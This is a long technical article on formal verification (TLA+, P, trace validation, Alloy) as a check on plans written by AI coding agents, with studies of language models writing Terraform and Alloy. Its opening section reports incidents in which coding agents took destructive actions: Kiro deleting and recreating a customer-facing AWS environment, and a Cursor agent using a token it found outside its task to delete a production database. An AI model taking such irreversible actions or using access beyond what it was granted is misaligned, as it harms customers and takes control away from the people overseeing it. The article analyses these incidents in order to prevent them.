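The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 *Financial Times* report on an AWS outage the previous December. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable." In both, the newspaper said, the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody had to give a second approval.

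Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption was brief and affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases were unaffected, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

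The two accounts differ more on the cause than on the action. Amazon's statement that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence does not deny that Kiro made the change. Neither account mentions a written plan that anyone reviewed, but "delete and recreate" is a plan with two steps, and a check could have rejected it without any information about Kiro. G(the environment exists), which requires the environment to exist at all times, fails after the first step even if the second succeeds. G(F(the environment exists)), which requires only that the environment always exist again eventually, can still hold, so checking that liveness property alone would have accepted the plan.

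The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, involved even less of a plan. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post on X, preserved on a paste site as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It sent a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

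Accounts differ on whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane wrote that the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task, that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, and that every Railway token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that Railway's setup process had not made the choice obvious. Railway's later note, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), again describes a long-lived token for the whole account, found on a developer's machine. Both sides therefore agree that the agent used a token nobody had given it for the task, and that the token allowed it to delete the volume.

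There was no plan to check because the agent used an older API that carried out deletions immediately, instead of Railway's dashboard, which collects changes for review before they take effect. Even a written plan would have helped only if the check had more information than the volume's ID, which does not show which environment the volume belongs to. According to Crane, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

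Crane first believed that the newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, whichever interface the request comes through, so the statement "It is possible to roll back" is now true for that period, where previously it was false. The hold protects against agents that write no plan, because it applies at a point every request must pass through. Runtime monitors such as Soteria's and the gates that Kubernetes places in front of a cluster work the same way.

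### Terraform written by language models

Grigorev's configuration had worked for years before the agent ran it with the wrong state. When a language model writes the configuration, that can be wrong as well. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested this on 186 AWS tasks, each with a request in plain English, a reference solution and a set of Rego rules describing what the request called for. Each configuration had to pass three checks in order:

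1. `terraform validate` looks for errors in syntax and for settings that the resource does not have.
2. `terraform plan` looks for problems that appear when Terraform works out the changes, such as missing files.
3. OPA tests whether the planned resources match the request.

GPT-5.4 passed all three checks on the first attempt in 62.4% of tasks, GPT-4o in 41.4% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, in 14.0%. Qwen failed mostly at the first check, often by using settings that don't exist. GPT-5.4's failures more often came later: 28 tasks failed validation, 14 failed planning and 28 produced a workable plan that broke the Rego rules. When GPT-4o could look up documentation and had up to three retries with the error messages, its pass rate rose to 84.4%.

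After the retries, 14 of GPT-4o's configurations still failed the Rego rules, and 11 of those passed once the language model could read the rules. Many of these rules required an exact name that was not in the request, such as "example" for a storage bucket. Of the remaining three, two had rules that contradicted themselves and one had a faulty query. A failed policy check can therefore mean that the rule is wrong or that whoever wrote the configuration was never told about it, and an agent that sees only the pass or fail result cannot tell which.

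*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven language models on 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. The prompts had three levels of security detail, with and without a worked example, and each model answered every version five times, producing 3,570 configurations. Two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, then checked the valid ones. Checkov tests for compliance with policies such as those on encryption and logging, and a configuration passed only if it broke none of them. Trivy failed a configuration if it found a problem of medium severity or worse.

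When the prompt did not mention security, no configuration from the three commercial language models passed Checkov, and at most five from each model passed Trivy. The table shows four of the seven language models. Its scanner results come from the most detailed prompts, which named the individual checks and the settings they required.

| Language model | Valid | Valid configurations that also produced a plan | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
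|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid configurations but did badly on both scanners, so validity is a poor guide to security here. But a Checkov failure does not always mean an exploitable vulnerability. The two most common failures were storage buckets without event notifications (583) and buckets without a copy in another region (534), and many harmless test buckets have neither. The language models in both studies also have successors, so the pass rates are weak evidence about the best models now available.

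Scanner output helped GPT-5.4 fix some errors. After one round of feedback, its Trivy pass rate across all prompts rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but its Checkov pass rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%. Vargas and colleagues attribute the difference to the repairs needed, since Trivy points to a specific resource, while satisfying Checkov often means adding new resources and connecting them to the rest.

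Static checks of this kind catch problems visible in the configuration or the plan, such as an unencrypted disk, a public bucket, a missing log, or a reference to something that does not exist. They can also catch some ordering errors. Terraform rejected configurations in which GPT-5.4 had made an encryption key and a log group depend on each other, so neither could be created first. The checks do not cover what happens if an apply stops halfway or another program changes the same resources. The benchmark tasks also involve creating new infrastructure, so they do not test whether a language model can safely change a running system.

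A static rule requiring deletion protection on every database would have helped at DataTalks.Club. With this setting on, AWS rejects any request to delete the database. Checking the rule requires only the configuration, so a missing or outdated state file doesn't affect the result. Grigorev turned the setting on after the incident. If it had been on that evening, the database would have survived, although Terraform could still have deleted the load balancers and the cluster before AWS rejected the database deletion. An agent with enough permissions can also turn the protection off, as alexeyondata acknowledges, but that takes an extra command.

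## Amazon's use of TLA+ since 2011: bugs found and the cost of specifications

A static rule can stop Terraform from deleting a database, but it cannot show what happens when servers crash, messages get lost and several programs act at once. Engineers at AWS have used TLA+ since 2011 to look for faults that arise in these conditions. Their accounts, and others from Microsoft and MongoDB, also show how much work it takes to write specifications and keep them accurate. These companies mostly specified protocols, the rules by which programs coordinate. Protocols run for years, whereas an agent's plan may run only once, so their findings about effort don't apply directly to agents' plans.

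### Bugs found in six specifications

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014) report in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* that seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. In every case it either exposed subtle bugs or gave the engineers enough confidence to make a risky optimization. Lamport adds in *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* that the number of systems had risen to 14 by the time the article appeared in print.

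The article gives results for six specifications. Some are in PlusCal, a notation that is closer to ordinary code and that a tool translates into TLA+. EBS, in the fourth row, provides virtual disks for rented servers.

| Service | What the specification covers | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
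| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, but one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and proof that an optimization was safe within the cases checked |

The bug that the engineers missed in the lock manager was a liveness bug. They had checked only safety properties.

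The DynamoDB specification covers how the service copies customers' data between data centers. Tim Rath, who created that mechanism, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten rented servers, TLC found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, mixed with other processing, could lose data. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps. Even with only three possible steps at each point, there would be about 50 quadrillion (3³⁵) sequences of that length, so nobody was likely to write a test for the one that lost data.

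Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed this bug, and Rath is convinced that more of the same would not have found it. Rath is an enthusiast, and the article has no comparison group, but a case from another company gives this view some support. In *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*, Lamport relays a report that an engineer using TLA+ found a bug in the search software Elasticsearch before any user had run into it. The developers fixed it in the next version. A user of the old version later reported a strange failure whose cause exactly matched the bug.

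TLC also caught a faulty fix. Bogdan Munteanu, another AWS engineer, specified an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing, and TLC reproduced it in a few seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when Munteanu added it to the specification, TLC found a different sequence of steps that led to the same failure. A second, stronger fix passed. An agent that repairs a rejected plan could easily make the same mistake, so the repaired plan also needs a full check.

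Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers at every level learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their spare time. The version published in 2015, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, calls the approach "surprisingly feasible for mainstream software development."

Amazon's engineers did not find TLA+ useful against gradual performance collapse. Suppose a server pauses briefly and some requests time out. Customers' programs retry, which adds load and slows the server further. The server still answers eventually, so the liveness property "every request eventually gets a response" holds even though the service is effectively down. TLA+ can express a limit on response time, but the disks, operating systems and networks underneath AWS do not guarantee one, so they considered such a property unrealistic. They knew of no practical way to predict this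 kind of collapse from a formal model.

### The move to P, and tests that run the real code

The estimate of two to three weeks was optimistic for most engineers. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Brooker and Desai reported that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. They think this is because it looks more like mathematics than like the programming languages most developers know. Several early users had taught themselves because they wanted to, which may explain why they found it easier.

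Many teams now use P, a language that AWS has developed since 2019. An engineer using P describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how most of Amazon's developers already think about their services. In the server replacement example, the plan, the cleanup job and each server could each be a separate state machine. A checker then explores different orders of messages and failures. The S3 team used P when it changed the service to always return the latest version of a file, and removed several design bugs early in development.

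TLC and P's checker examine a formal model of the design. AWS also uses two methods that run the real code:

- **Deterministic simulation** runs a whole distributed system in a single thread. The simulator controls the timing, the order of messages and every other source of randomness, so developers can test an order that caused trouble before or try many at random.
- **Fault injection** causes failures on purpose in a test system or in production, such as a server that stops or a disk that stalls. Amazon.com ran 733 of these experiments to prepare for its Prime Day sale in 2024.

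Both methods can expose coding errors that aren't in the design. Fault injection can also reveal that a backup server fails to take over, even though the formal model assumes it will. Neither usually covers every possible order of events. Brooker and Desai recommend combining fault injection with a formal specification, because comparing the system's behavior with the specification catches more bugs than looking for errors in logs.

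Brooker and Desai also return to performance collapse, which engineers now call a metastable failure when the system cannot recover without help. EC2's backlog of expired leases in October 2025 followed this pattern. AWS engineers study such failures by simulating the flow of requests over time, sometimes with their existing TLA+ or P models. They can estimate how often a response will be late by adding probabilities to TLC's exploration. Brooker and Desai describe the tools for this as expensive and still at an early stage.

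Brooker and Desai do not say how much AWS's specifications cost. They argue that the cost is spread over several uses, since engineers can use one specification to check a design, check the running system's logs and simulate its performance. They also count the savings from optimizations. While modeling Aurora, a relational database, engineers found a way to reduce a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property.

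### ShardStore: a fifth more code

For ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disks, AWS wanted to check the code as well as the design, but a full mathematical proof would have taken too much work. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* puts the effort for such proofs at up to ten times that of building the system. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's less laborious method, which relies on reference models, much simpler programs that should give the same answers as the real components. For the complicated structure that records where each piece of data is on disk, the reference model is an ordinary lookup table.

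The main check works as follows:

1. A program generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing, reading and deleting data.
2. It runs the sequence on both the real component and the reference model.
3. After each operation, it compares the two sets of stored data.
4. If they differ, it shortens the sequence as far as it can while the failure still occurs.

The engineers extended the reference models to define which recent changes a crash may lose, so that they could test crash behavior. They tested concurrent operations with model checkers that run the real code in different interleavings. One checker tries every interleaving of small, critical pieces of code. Another randomly samples interleavings of larger tests, some of which have more than a million atomic steps.

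The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching production: five in ordinary operation, five in crash recovery and six in concurrent operation. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. ShardStore has 44,048 lines of code, the reference models have 450, and the checks have 8,422. Together, the models and checks are about a fifth the size of ShardStore's code, while the proof projects that Bornholt and colleagues cite needed three to ten times as much proof as code.

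The method took less work than a proof, but far more than Rath's DynamoDB specification, which took a couple of weeks. Two specialists worked on it full-time for nine months and a third for three months, a total of 21 person-months. Random testing can also miss bugs. The team caught one in code review that the checks should have found but didn't, because every test used such a large cache that the faulty code almost never ran. The checks also don't cover crashes during concurrent operations, which the team had found no effective way to check automatically.

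The specialists first wrote reference models in languages such as Alloy and Promela (Spin's language), but switched to Rust, the language of ShardStore, when they discussed who would maintain the models. The engineers use the models in place of real components in their everyday tests. If they change a component without updating its model, the build fails. By 2021, engineers with no background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test code.

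### Checking a specification against the logs

A separate TLA+ file can go out of date without breaking the build. According to Newcombe and colleagues, engineers usually ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design, and the answer is "we don't."

Trace validation looks for differences between specification and code by comparing recorded behavior of the real system with what the specification allows. One of the fullest accounts comes from Microsoft, where Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, applied it to software behind one of the company's cloud ledgers. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) keeps copies of a log of transactions on several servers. The servers elect a leader, and an entry counts as committed once the leader has copied it to a majority of them. The engineers validated the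 protocol in these steps:

1. They added 15 log statements to the code, at points where a server sends or receives a message or changes its role. Each one records values that correspond to variables in the specification.
2. They ran tests that delay, reorder and drop messages. A single clock in the test program put all the servers' events in order.
3. They removed events that the specification does not cover, such as the first startup of the network.
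4. They wrote a second specification, which reuses the transitions of the main one but allows each transition only if it matches the next line of the log.
5. TLC searched for an execution that matches the log from start to finish.
6. If there was none, they looked at the last line TLC had managed to match and worked out whether the logging, the specification or the code was wrong.

In ordinary model checking, TLC looks for a bad execution among all those the formal model allows. When checking a log, it can stop as soon as it finds one execution that fits. Searching depth-first, which means following one path as far as possible before trying another, cut the time for one log from about an hour to less than a second.

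Logs are usually incomplete. CCF's logs don't record lost messages, so the second specification allows messages to be lost before any step. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) let developers record only some of the variables, and TLC tries to fill in the rest. They found discrepancies between specification and code in every program they tested.

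The server replacement plan shows the risk of leaving details out of a log. Suppose the specification requires the plan to wait until the new server is up, but the real script doesn't wait. The log has two lines, "start new server" and "switch traffic." TLC can match both to an execution in which the server came up in between, so the log passes. If the second line also records that the new server was still starting, the specification allows no matching execution and the check fails.

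Before Howard and colleagues began trace validation, they had been fixing errors that existed only in the specification, while the code had bugs that the specification could not reveal. In one case, the logs showed that a number the leader keeps for each server could go down after that server rejected a message, whereas in the specification it stayed the same. The logs did not show whether this difference was dangerous. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code, and TLC then found a 34-state counterexample in which the leader wrongly treated entries as committed. They turned the counterexample into an ordinary test, which confirmed the bug in the real system.

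Across the whole project, the team found six serious bugs, five of safety and one of liveness, and fixed them all before they affected customers. Ordinary model checking, rather than trace validation, caught an error in how servers counted votes, after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. Existing tests had already been triggering another bug, but the conditions they checked were too weak to catch it.

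### Why MongoDB gave up

The database company MongoDB had tried the same approach a few years earlier and abandoned it. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, started with a short specification of how servers determine which data a majority of them have stored. They hoped to check the logs of hundreds of tests against it and then do the same for other specifications. They tried only five handwritten tests and one randomized test, and only one of the handwritten tests produced logs that matched the specification.

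Recording the state of a running server was the hardest part because many threads change it at once. It took about a month to find places in the code where a log statement could read all the variables consistently. The specification was also too simple, since it assumed that there is never more than one leader, whereas the real system can briefly have two. The engineers added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines, which raised the time for model checking from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

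| Project | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, agreement between servers | 1 day for logging, then about 2 engineer-months | Helped find serious bugs; now part of the routine tests |
| CCF, guarantees to customers | About 1 engineer-week | Succeeded without changes to CCF's code |
| MongoDB, replication | 10 weeks | Abandoned |
| MongoDB, tests generated from a specification | 4 weeks | 4,913 tests, all passed |

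In the last row, a program turned every execution of a small specification into a test of the code, rather than checking logs against a specification. The specification covered the rules for merging changes that several people make to the same list. An engineer had translated it directly from about 1,000 lines of code, and TLC exposed an infinite loop in that code while checking the specification. The generated tests covered every branch of the merge rules, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests. This method works for a self-contained function, but it is much harder to use for a database whose servers may elect a new leader at any time.

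Davis and colleagues expected MongoDB's second specification to take nearly as much work as the first, because the two would share no variables and the second would need new log statements. CCF's second specification, however, took a week. By then, the engineers had improved TLC and gained experience, and they could observe everything they needed through CCF's public interface. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, a later review of the MongoDB project, Davis (2025) recommends writing specifications around events that are easy to observe, such as network messages.

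### What an agent's plan could reuse

When Rath designed a feature for moving data between data centers, he added it to his existing DynamoDB specification, and TLC found a subtle bug in the first design. An agent's plan could in principle build on a formal model of the infrastructure in the same way. In the server replacement example, three of the four variables describe the servers and the traffic, and only the step counter belongs to the plan.

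| Part of the specification | Server replacement example | For the next plan |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | What starting and deleting a server do; a new server may fail to start | Reuse |
| Other automation | The cleanup job | Reuse |
| Standing properties | Traffic only goes to a server that is up | Reuse |
| Starting state | Old server up, new server absent | Read from the live system |
| Steps | Their order, the wait and the abort branch | Write anew |
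| Goal | Finished or cleanly aborted | Write anew, or adapt |

The time required depends heavily on the last two rows, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the reusable parts take three weeks (120 hours) to write and one day a month (96 hours a year) to maintain. In the first year, that is about five minutes per plan for a team that runs 200 plans a month, and nearly two hours per plan for a team that runs 10. But if an engineer also needs half a day to write out the steps and goal of each plan, 200 plans a month require another 9,600 hours a year, which is full-time work for about five people.

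Reuse therefore makes checking practical only if software writes the steps. A program can do this for Terraform plans, but a plan in prose or shell commands needs a language model, which may mistranslate it. Language models may also reduce the work of writing the reusable parts. *Specula* (2026) uses Claude Code to produce TLA+ specifications from existing code, and its developers have used it to check 48 open-source systems.

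The division also fits Brooker's argument in *Formal Methods* (2024) that formal design saves money by avoiding rework, but saves less where requirements change quickly. Server behavior and the traffic rule change slowly, while each request to an agent can bring a new goal.

Searching for very rare sequences is less useful for a plan that runs once. When Newcombe and colleagues wrote, S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second, so a fault with a one-in-a-billion chance per request would occur about every 15 minutes. At 2,400 plans a year, a fault with the same chance per plan would occur about once in 400,000 years. Long searches are therefore more useful for software that runs constantly, such as the cleanup job or the program that carries out agents' plans. For a single plan, a quick search for likely mistakes, such as a missing wait, may be enough. Those mistakes can include races,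 because a step in the cloud may take minutes, which gives other programs, such as the cleanup job, time to act.

One formal model can be reused for only some kinds of plan. MongoDB's experience suggests that a model of servers would save little work on a plan that changes only user permissions, since the two have few variables in common. Plans may also need different levels of detail. One plan may be safe to check with "delete server" as a single atomic step, while another depends on what happens halfway through. A model that serves both needs the finer steps, which means more states to search for every plan.

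The reusable part will also become outdated as the cloud provider changes its services, but agents make this easier to detect. Every tool call and its result can be logged, so each completed plan can test the formal model. As with CCF's second specification, nobody has to add log statements inside the services. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) applies this idea to audit records from Kubernetes clusters.

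Engineers can use such logs to check a model only against actions that someone has already taken. If the DataTalks.Club agent had worked from a formal model in which snapshots survive the deletion of a database, months of logs without a deletion would have been consistent with it. To find that error safely, an engineer would have to create a disposable database, delete it and check which backups remain.

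## Alloy and the Chord protocol: small searches that find design errors

Amazon's TLA+ specifications follow a system through many steps. Some infrastructure errors take only one step when the parts are arranged badly, such as removing a firewall rule that was the only thing keeping a database private. Alloy is designed to search through possible arrangements. Its best-known success is an analysis of Chord, a protocol that lets machines join and leave a ring.

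### How Alloy searches

An Alloy model consists of sets of objects and relations between them. A relation is a set of pairs or longer tuples. For example, a relation called "uses" might contain the pair (shop, orders) to record that the shop service uses the orders database. Facts are constraints that every arrangement of objects and relations must satisfy, and assertions are statements that should follow from the facts.

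A formal model with no facts allows every arrangement, and each fact rules some out. A fact that is too strong can therefore hide a real error, just as ChatGPT's merged steps hid the DynamoDB race. *Alloy* (Jackson, 2019), an overview by one of the language's developers, advises assuming as little as possible about the environment, since any assumption may be wrong.

To check an assertion, the user picks a scope, which is the largest number of objects of each kind to consider. One relation among five objects has 25 possible pairs, each present or absent, so it can take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) values. Five such relations have about 10³⁷ combinations, far too many to try one at a time. Alloy's analyser instead turns the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem:

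1. Each possible pair becomes a yes-or-no variable.
2. The facts and the opposite of the assertion become one logical formula over those variables.
3. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true.

If the solver finds such values, they describe a counterexample. If none exist, the assertion holds for every arrangement within the scope. The solver can usually rule out counterexamples after examining a tiny part of the space, because once a few values contradict a fact, it can skip every arrangement containing them.

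### Removing one network rule

Suppose an agent plans to delete a firewall rule that looks unused. In plain notation, the formal model could be:

```
Places:     the internet, services, databases
uses:       links each service to one database
Rules:      each allows or denies connections
            from a set of places to a set of places
open(a, b): some allow rule covers a to b,
            and no deny rule covers a to b

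Private:    for every database d, not open(internet, d)
Connected:  for every service s that uses d, open(s, d)

Plan:       rules after = rules before, without rule r
Assert:     if Private and Connected hold before the plan,
            both hold after it
```

The assertion fails, and its counterexamples are tiny. The table shows the results as an engineer restricts which rules the plan may remove.

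| Rules the plan may remove | A failing case |
|---|---|
| Any rule | One database, a rule that lets everyone connect to it, and a rule that denies the internet. Removing the second rule exposes the database. |
| Allow rules only | One service, its database, and the rule that connects them. Removing the rule cuts the service off. |
| An allow rule, if another allow rule covers all the same connections | None |

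The last row holds for networks of any size, because removing a rule that another one duplicates leaves every connection as it was.

"Open" here means a direct connection. If it also included connections through other servers, any database behind a public website would count as exposed, and Private and Connected could not both hold for that site. An engineer has to decide which meaning is right before the check can be useful.

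This search covers all small networks. To check one particular plan, a program could load the real servers and rules instead of choosing a scope. The result would then depend on the inventory, just as a check that uses a Terraform state file depends on that file.

### When small cases are enough

Alloy needs a scope because no algorithm can settle every statement in its logic for arrangements of all sizes. The small-scope hypothesis, that most errors show up in some small case, is the reason for limiting the search. According to Jackson, people on many Alloy projects have repeated their searches at several scopes and found that a small scope would have caught every bug they discovered.

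Small examples can also expose students' mistakes. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, used thousands of wrong Alloy formulas that students had submitted for 43 requirements. For most of the requirements, two valid and two invalid examples, with at most three objects of each main kind, would have exposed every wrong formula.

Such evidence includes only the bugs that somebody found. If a firewall accepts at most 50 rules, a plan that adds one will fail only where 50 already exist, and a search limited to five rules will miss the problem. A passed check covers only cases up to the size searched, and it gives no probability that larger ones are safe. Quotas of this kind are also awkward to express, because Alloy handles numbers as strings of bits and slows down badly as the numbers get larger.

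### Zave's analysis of Chord

Chord, published in 2001, lets many machines store data together without a central server. Each machine has a number and keeps a short list of the machines that follow it in numerical order. It normally uses the first entry, and the others are backups in case that machine fails. The highest number wraps around to the lowest, so the first entries form a ring. Machines regularly check with their neighbors for changes and repair their lists.

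Chord's designers named "provable correctness" as one of its three distinguishing features. Their central claim was a liveness property: once machines stop joining and failing, the ring eventually repairs itself and every machine can reach every other. A later paper also listed properties that were supposed to be invariants.

Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, tested these claims in 2012 in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*. The formal model of the full protocol took about 100 lines of Alloy. Zave expressed the claimed invariants as seven properties and found that none of them held for the original version, even under the designers' assumptions about failures. Four of the seven are necessary for the ring to recover.

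One failure starts from a healthy ring of two machines, A and B, whose lists have two entries each:

1. A's list is B, then A itself, because the ring has no third machine. B's list is A, then B.
2. C joins after A, and D joins after B. A's list is now C, then A, and B's is D, then B. Neither has refreshed its second entry.
3. C and D fail.
4. A and B fall back on their second entries, so each now points to itself.

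The ring has split into two rings of one machine, and the protocol can't rejoin them. When three machines join a ring of three and then fail in the same way, the survivors form a ring in the wrong order. Larger rings with an even number of machines also split, and those with an odd number also lose their order.

The split involves only four machines, but it takes 14 events, counting each join, message, update and failure. In this model, Alloy could only search sequences of fewer than five events. Zave therefore checked single events, looking for any that could turn a state satisfying a proposed invariant into one that broke it. This method avoids long sequences, but it may start from a state the protocol can never reach. When repeated adjustments to the invariant did not settle the matter, Zave worked backward by hand from a broken ring to a real starting state, then used the analyser to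 confirm each step. A typical sequence had 20 events, so the small-scope hypothesis held for the number of machines but not for the number of steps.

The practical importance of the errors is less certain. In a review printed with the article, David Wetherall noted that working systems must survive worse failures than the formal model contains, and may have other ways to repair a broken ring, such as restarting isolated machines. Responding later to similar criticism, Zave said that some implementations still had the original flaws and that users had reported that Chord implementations were unreliable.

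### What a correct version needed

Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, gave a corrected protocol that is about as fast as the original. Each machine fills its whole list whenever it joins the network or repairs the list, instead of leaving gaps for a later update. It also checks that another machine is alive before adding a pointer to it, so a dead machine can no longer replace a live one.

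The starting state had to change too. Chord originally began with one machine. If two others join it, each fills its list with two entries for that machine, and they lose contact with each other if it fails. The corrected version starts with at least r + 1 machines that no list skips over, where r is the length of each list. Typical lists have two to five entries, so three to six such machines protect a ring that may have millions of members. In an earlier attempt, *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), Zave required a few machines that never leave, which is harder to guarantee.

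The new invariant requires that every list contain at least one live machine and that at least r + 1 machines appear in every list that passes them. Finding it took what Zave called a "very long and arduous search." Zave then proved by hand that the protocol works for rings of any size. The analyser separately checked the proof's theorems for up to nine machines and lists of up to three entries, but it did not check the argument that every repair makes progress.

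Zave reports that, with lists of two entries, going from five machines to six exposed many new counterexamples in draft versions, but going to seven or more exposed none. Checks that stopped at five machines would have passed some faulty drafts. Zave's web page on the project also corrects an error in the published hand proof of one theorem, which the analyser had already checked at small sizes.

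### Choosing between Alloy and TLA+

Amazon's engineers concluded from Zave's results that formal methods could be worthwhile for real distributed systems, and they tried Alloy first. They liked its emphasis on sets and relations, but Newcombe and colleagues write that it was not expressive enough for many of their uses. They found no practical way to represent sequences of records with several fields, which are common in the algorithms they wanted to check. TLA+ could express these structures, and TLC could follow long executions such as the 35-step data loss in DynamoDB.

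Jackson wrote in 2019 that Alloy analyses were still typically limited to short sequences of steps. Version 6 has since added temporal logic, so users can state properties with "always" and "eventually" instead of building their own representation of time. Alloy's advantage is still in describing structure. It has an operator for "reachable through any number of links," whereas Zave had to write a separate C program for each such property when using Spin. For the server replacement plan, TLA+ is better suited to checking the race with the cleanup job, and Alloy to checking whether the firewall lets the new server reach its database.

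TLA+ can also expose errors like Chord's. Azmy, Merz and Weidenbach note that another researcher used the TLA+ proof tools to find similar problems in Pastry, a comparable protocol.

Some academic work with Alloy has reached real products, although *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the language's use as "largely confined to academia." A University of Washington team used Alloy to check the safety case for a radiotherapy machine and fixed several dangerous flaws in new control software before deployment. Other researchers used it to develop rules for how Nvidia's graphics chips order memory operations. The Margrave tool uses Alloy's underlying engine to analyze firewall configurations.

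Figures for staff time are scarce. The most useful measure of effort in Jackson's overview comes from a web security study at Berkeley and Stanford. The researchers wrote a 2,000-line library describing how browsers and servers behave, then added 20 to 214 lines for each of five security mechanisms. The analyser found every bug within two minutes at a scope of eight, including three previously unreported vulnerabilities.

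### Language models writing and repairing Alloy

Hong and colleagues gave two language models English descriptions of 11 simple properties of graphs and relations, such as "no element is related to itself," and asked them to write 20 different formulas for each property. The analyser then compared each formula with a correct one, using examples with up to three objects.

| Language model | Correct | Rejected for syntax | Valid Alloy with the wrong meaning |
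|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 107 of 220 | 57 | 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 158 of 220 | 35 | 27 |

Writing 20 versions of a formula is harder than writing one, and both models produced at least one correct formula for every property. Syntax errors do little harm because the analyser rejects them immediately. The formulas in the last column are more dangerous because they run normally but check something other than the intended property. The properties tested are textbook examples that the models may have seen in training.

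Examples can help catch a wrong formula when there is no correct one to compare it with. For each of their 43 requirements, Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 to write three arrangements that satisfied it and three that broke it. When the prompt included several worked examples, 247 of the 258 arrangements were valid, at a total cost of $3.56. Without worked examples, only 118 were valid, and most of the invalid ones had syntax errors.

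They then ran the arrangements against the students' wrong formulas, using only requirements for which GPT-5 had produced a complete valid set. With one arrangement of each kind, an average of 38% of the wrong formulas per requirement went undetected. With five of each, the average fell to 6.4%. For the network rule, the arrangements might include a database that only its own service can reach, which should pass, and one open to the internet, which should fail. An engineer can judge pictures of these arrangements without reading Alloy.

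GPT-5's remaining mistakes were often misreadings. One requirement was that a professor cannot teach colleagues, meaning professors who share a course. GPT-5 repeatedly took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had. If the same language model writes both the formula and the examples, both may contain the same misreading, and the examples would then match the wrong formula.

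Language models can also repair faulty Alloy specifications. In *Towards More Dependable Specifications*, Hasan, Alhanahnah and colleagues compared GPT-4 with four conventional repair tools on 1,974 faulty specifications, nearly all from one collection of student exercises. In the most successful setup, the analyser tested each repair GPT-4 proposed, and GPT-4 tried again if the repair failed. Hasan and colleagues report that this method repaired 1,348 of the student exercises, while ATR, the best conventional tool, repaired 1,286. But their table lists 161 GPT-4 repairs in a group of only 61 specifications. Without that group, ATR leads by 1,243 to 1,187 out of 1,875, so the claimed advantage is doubtful.

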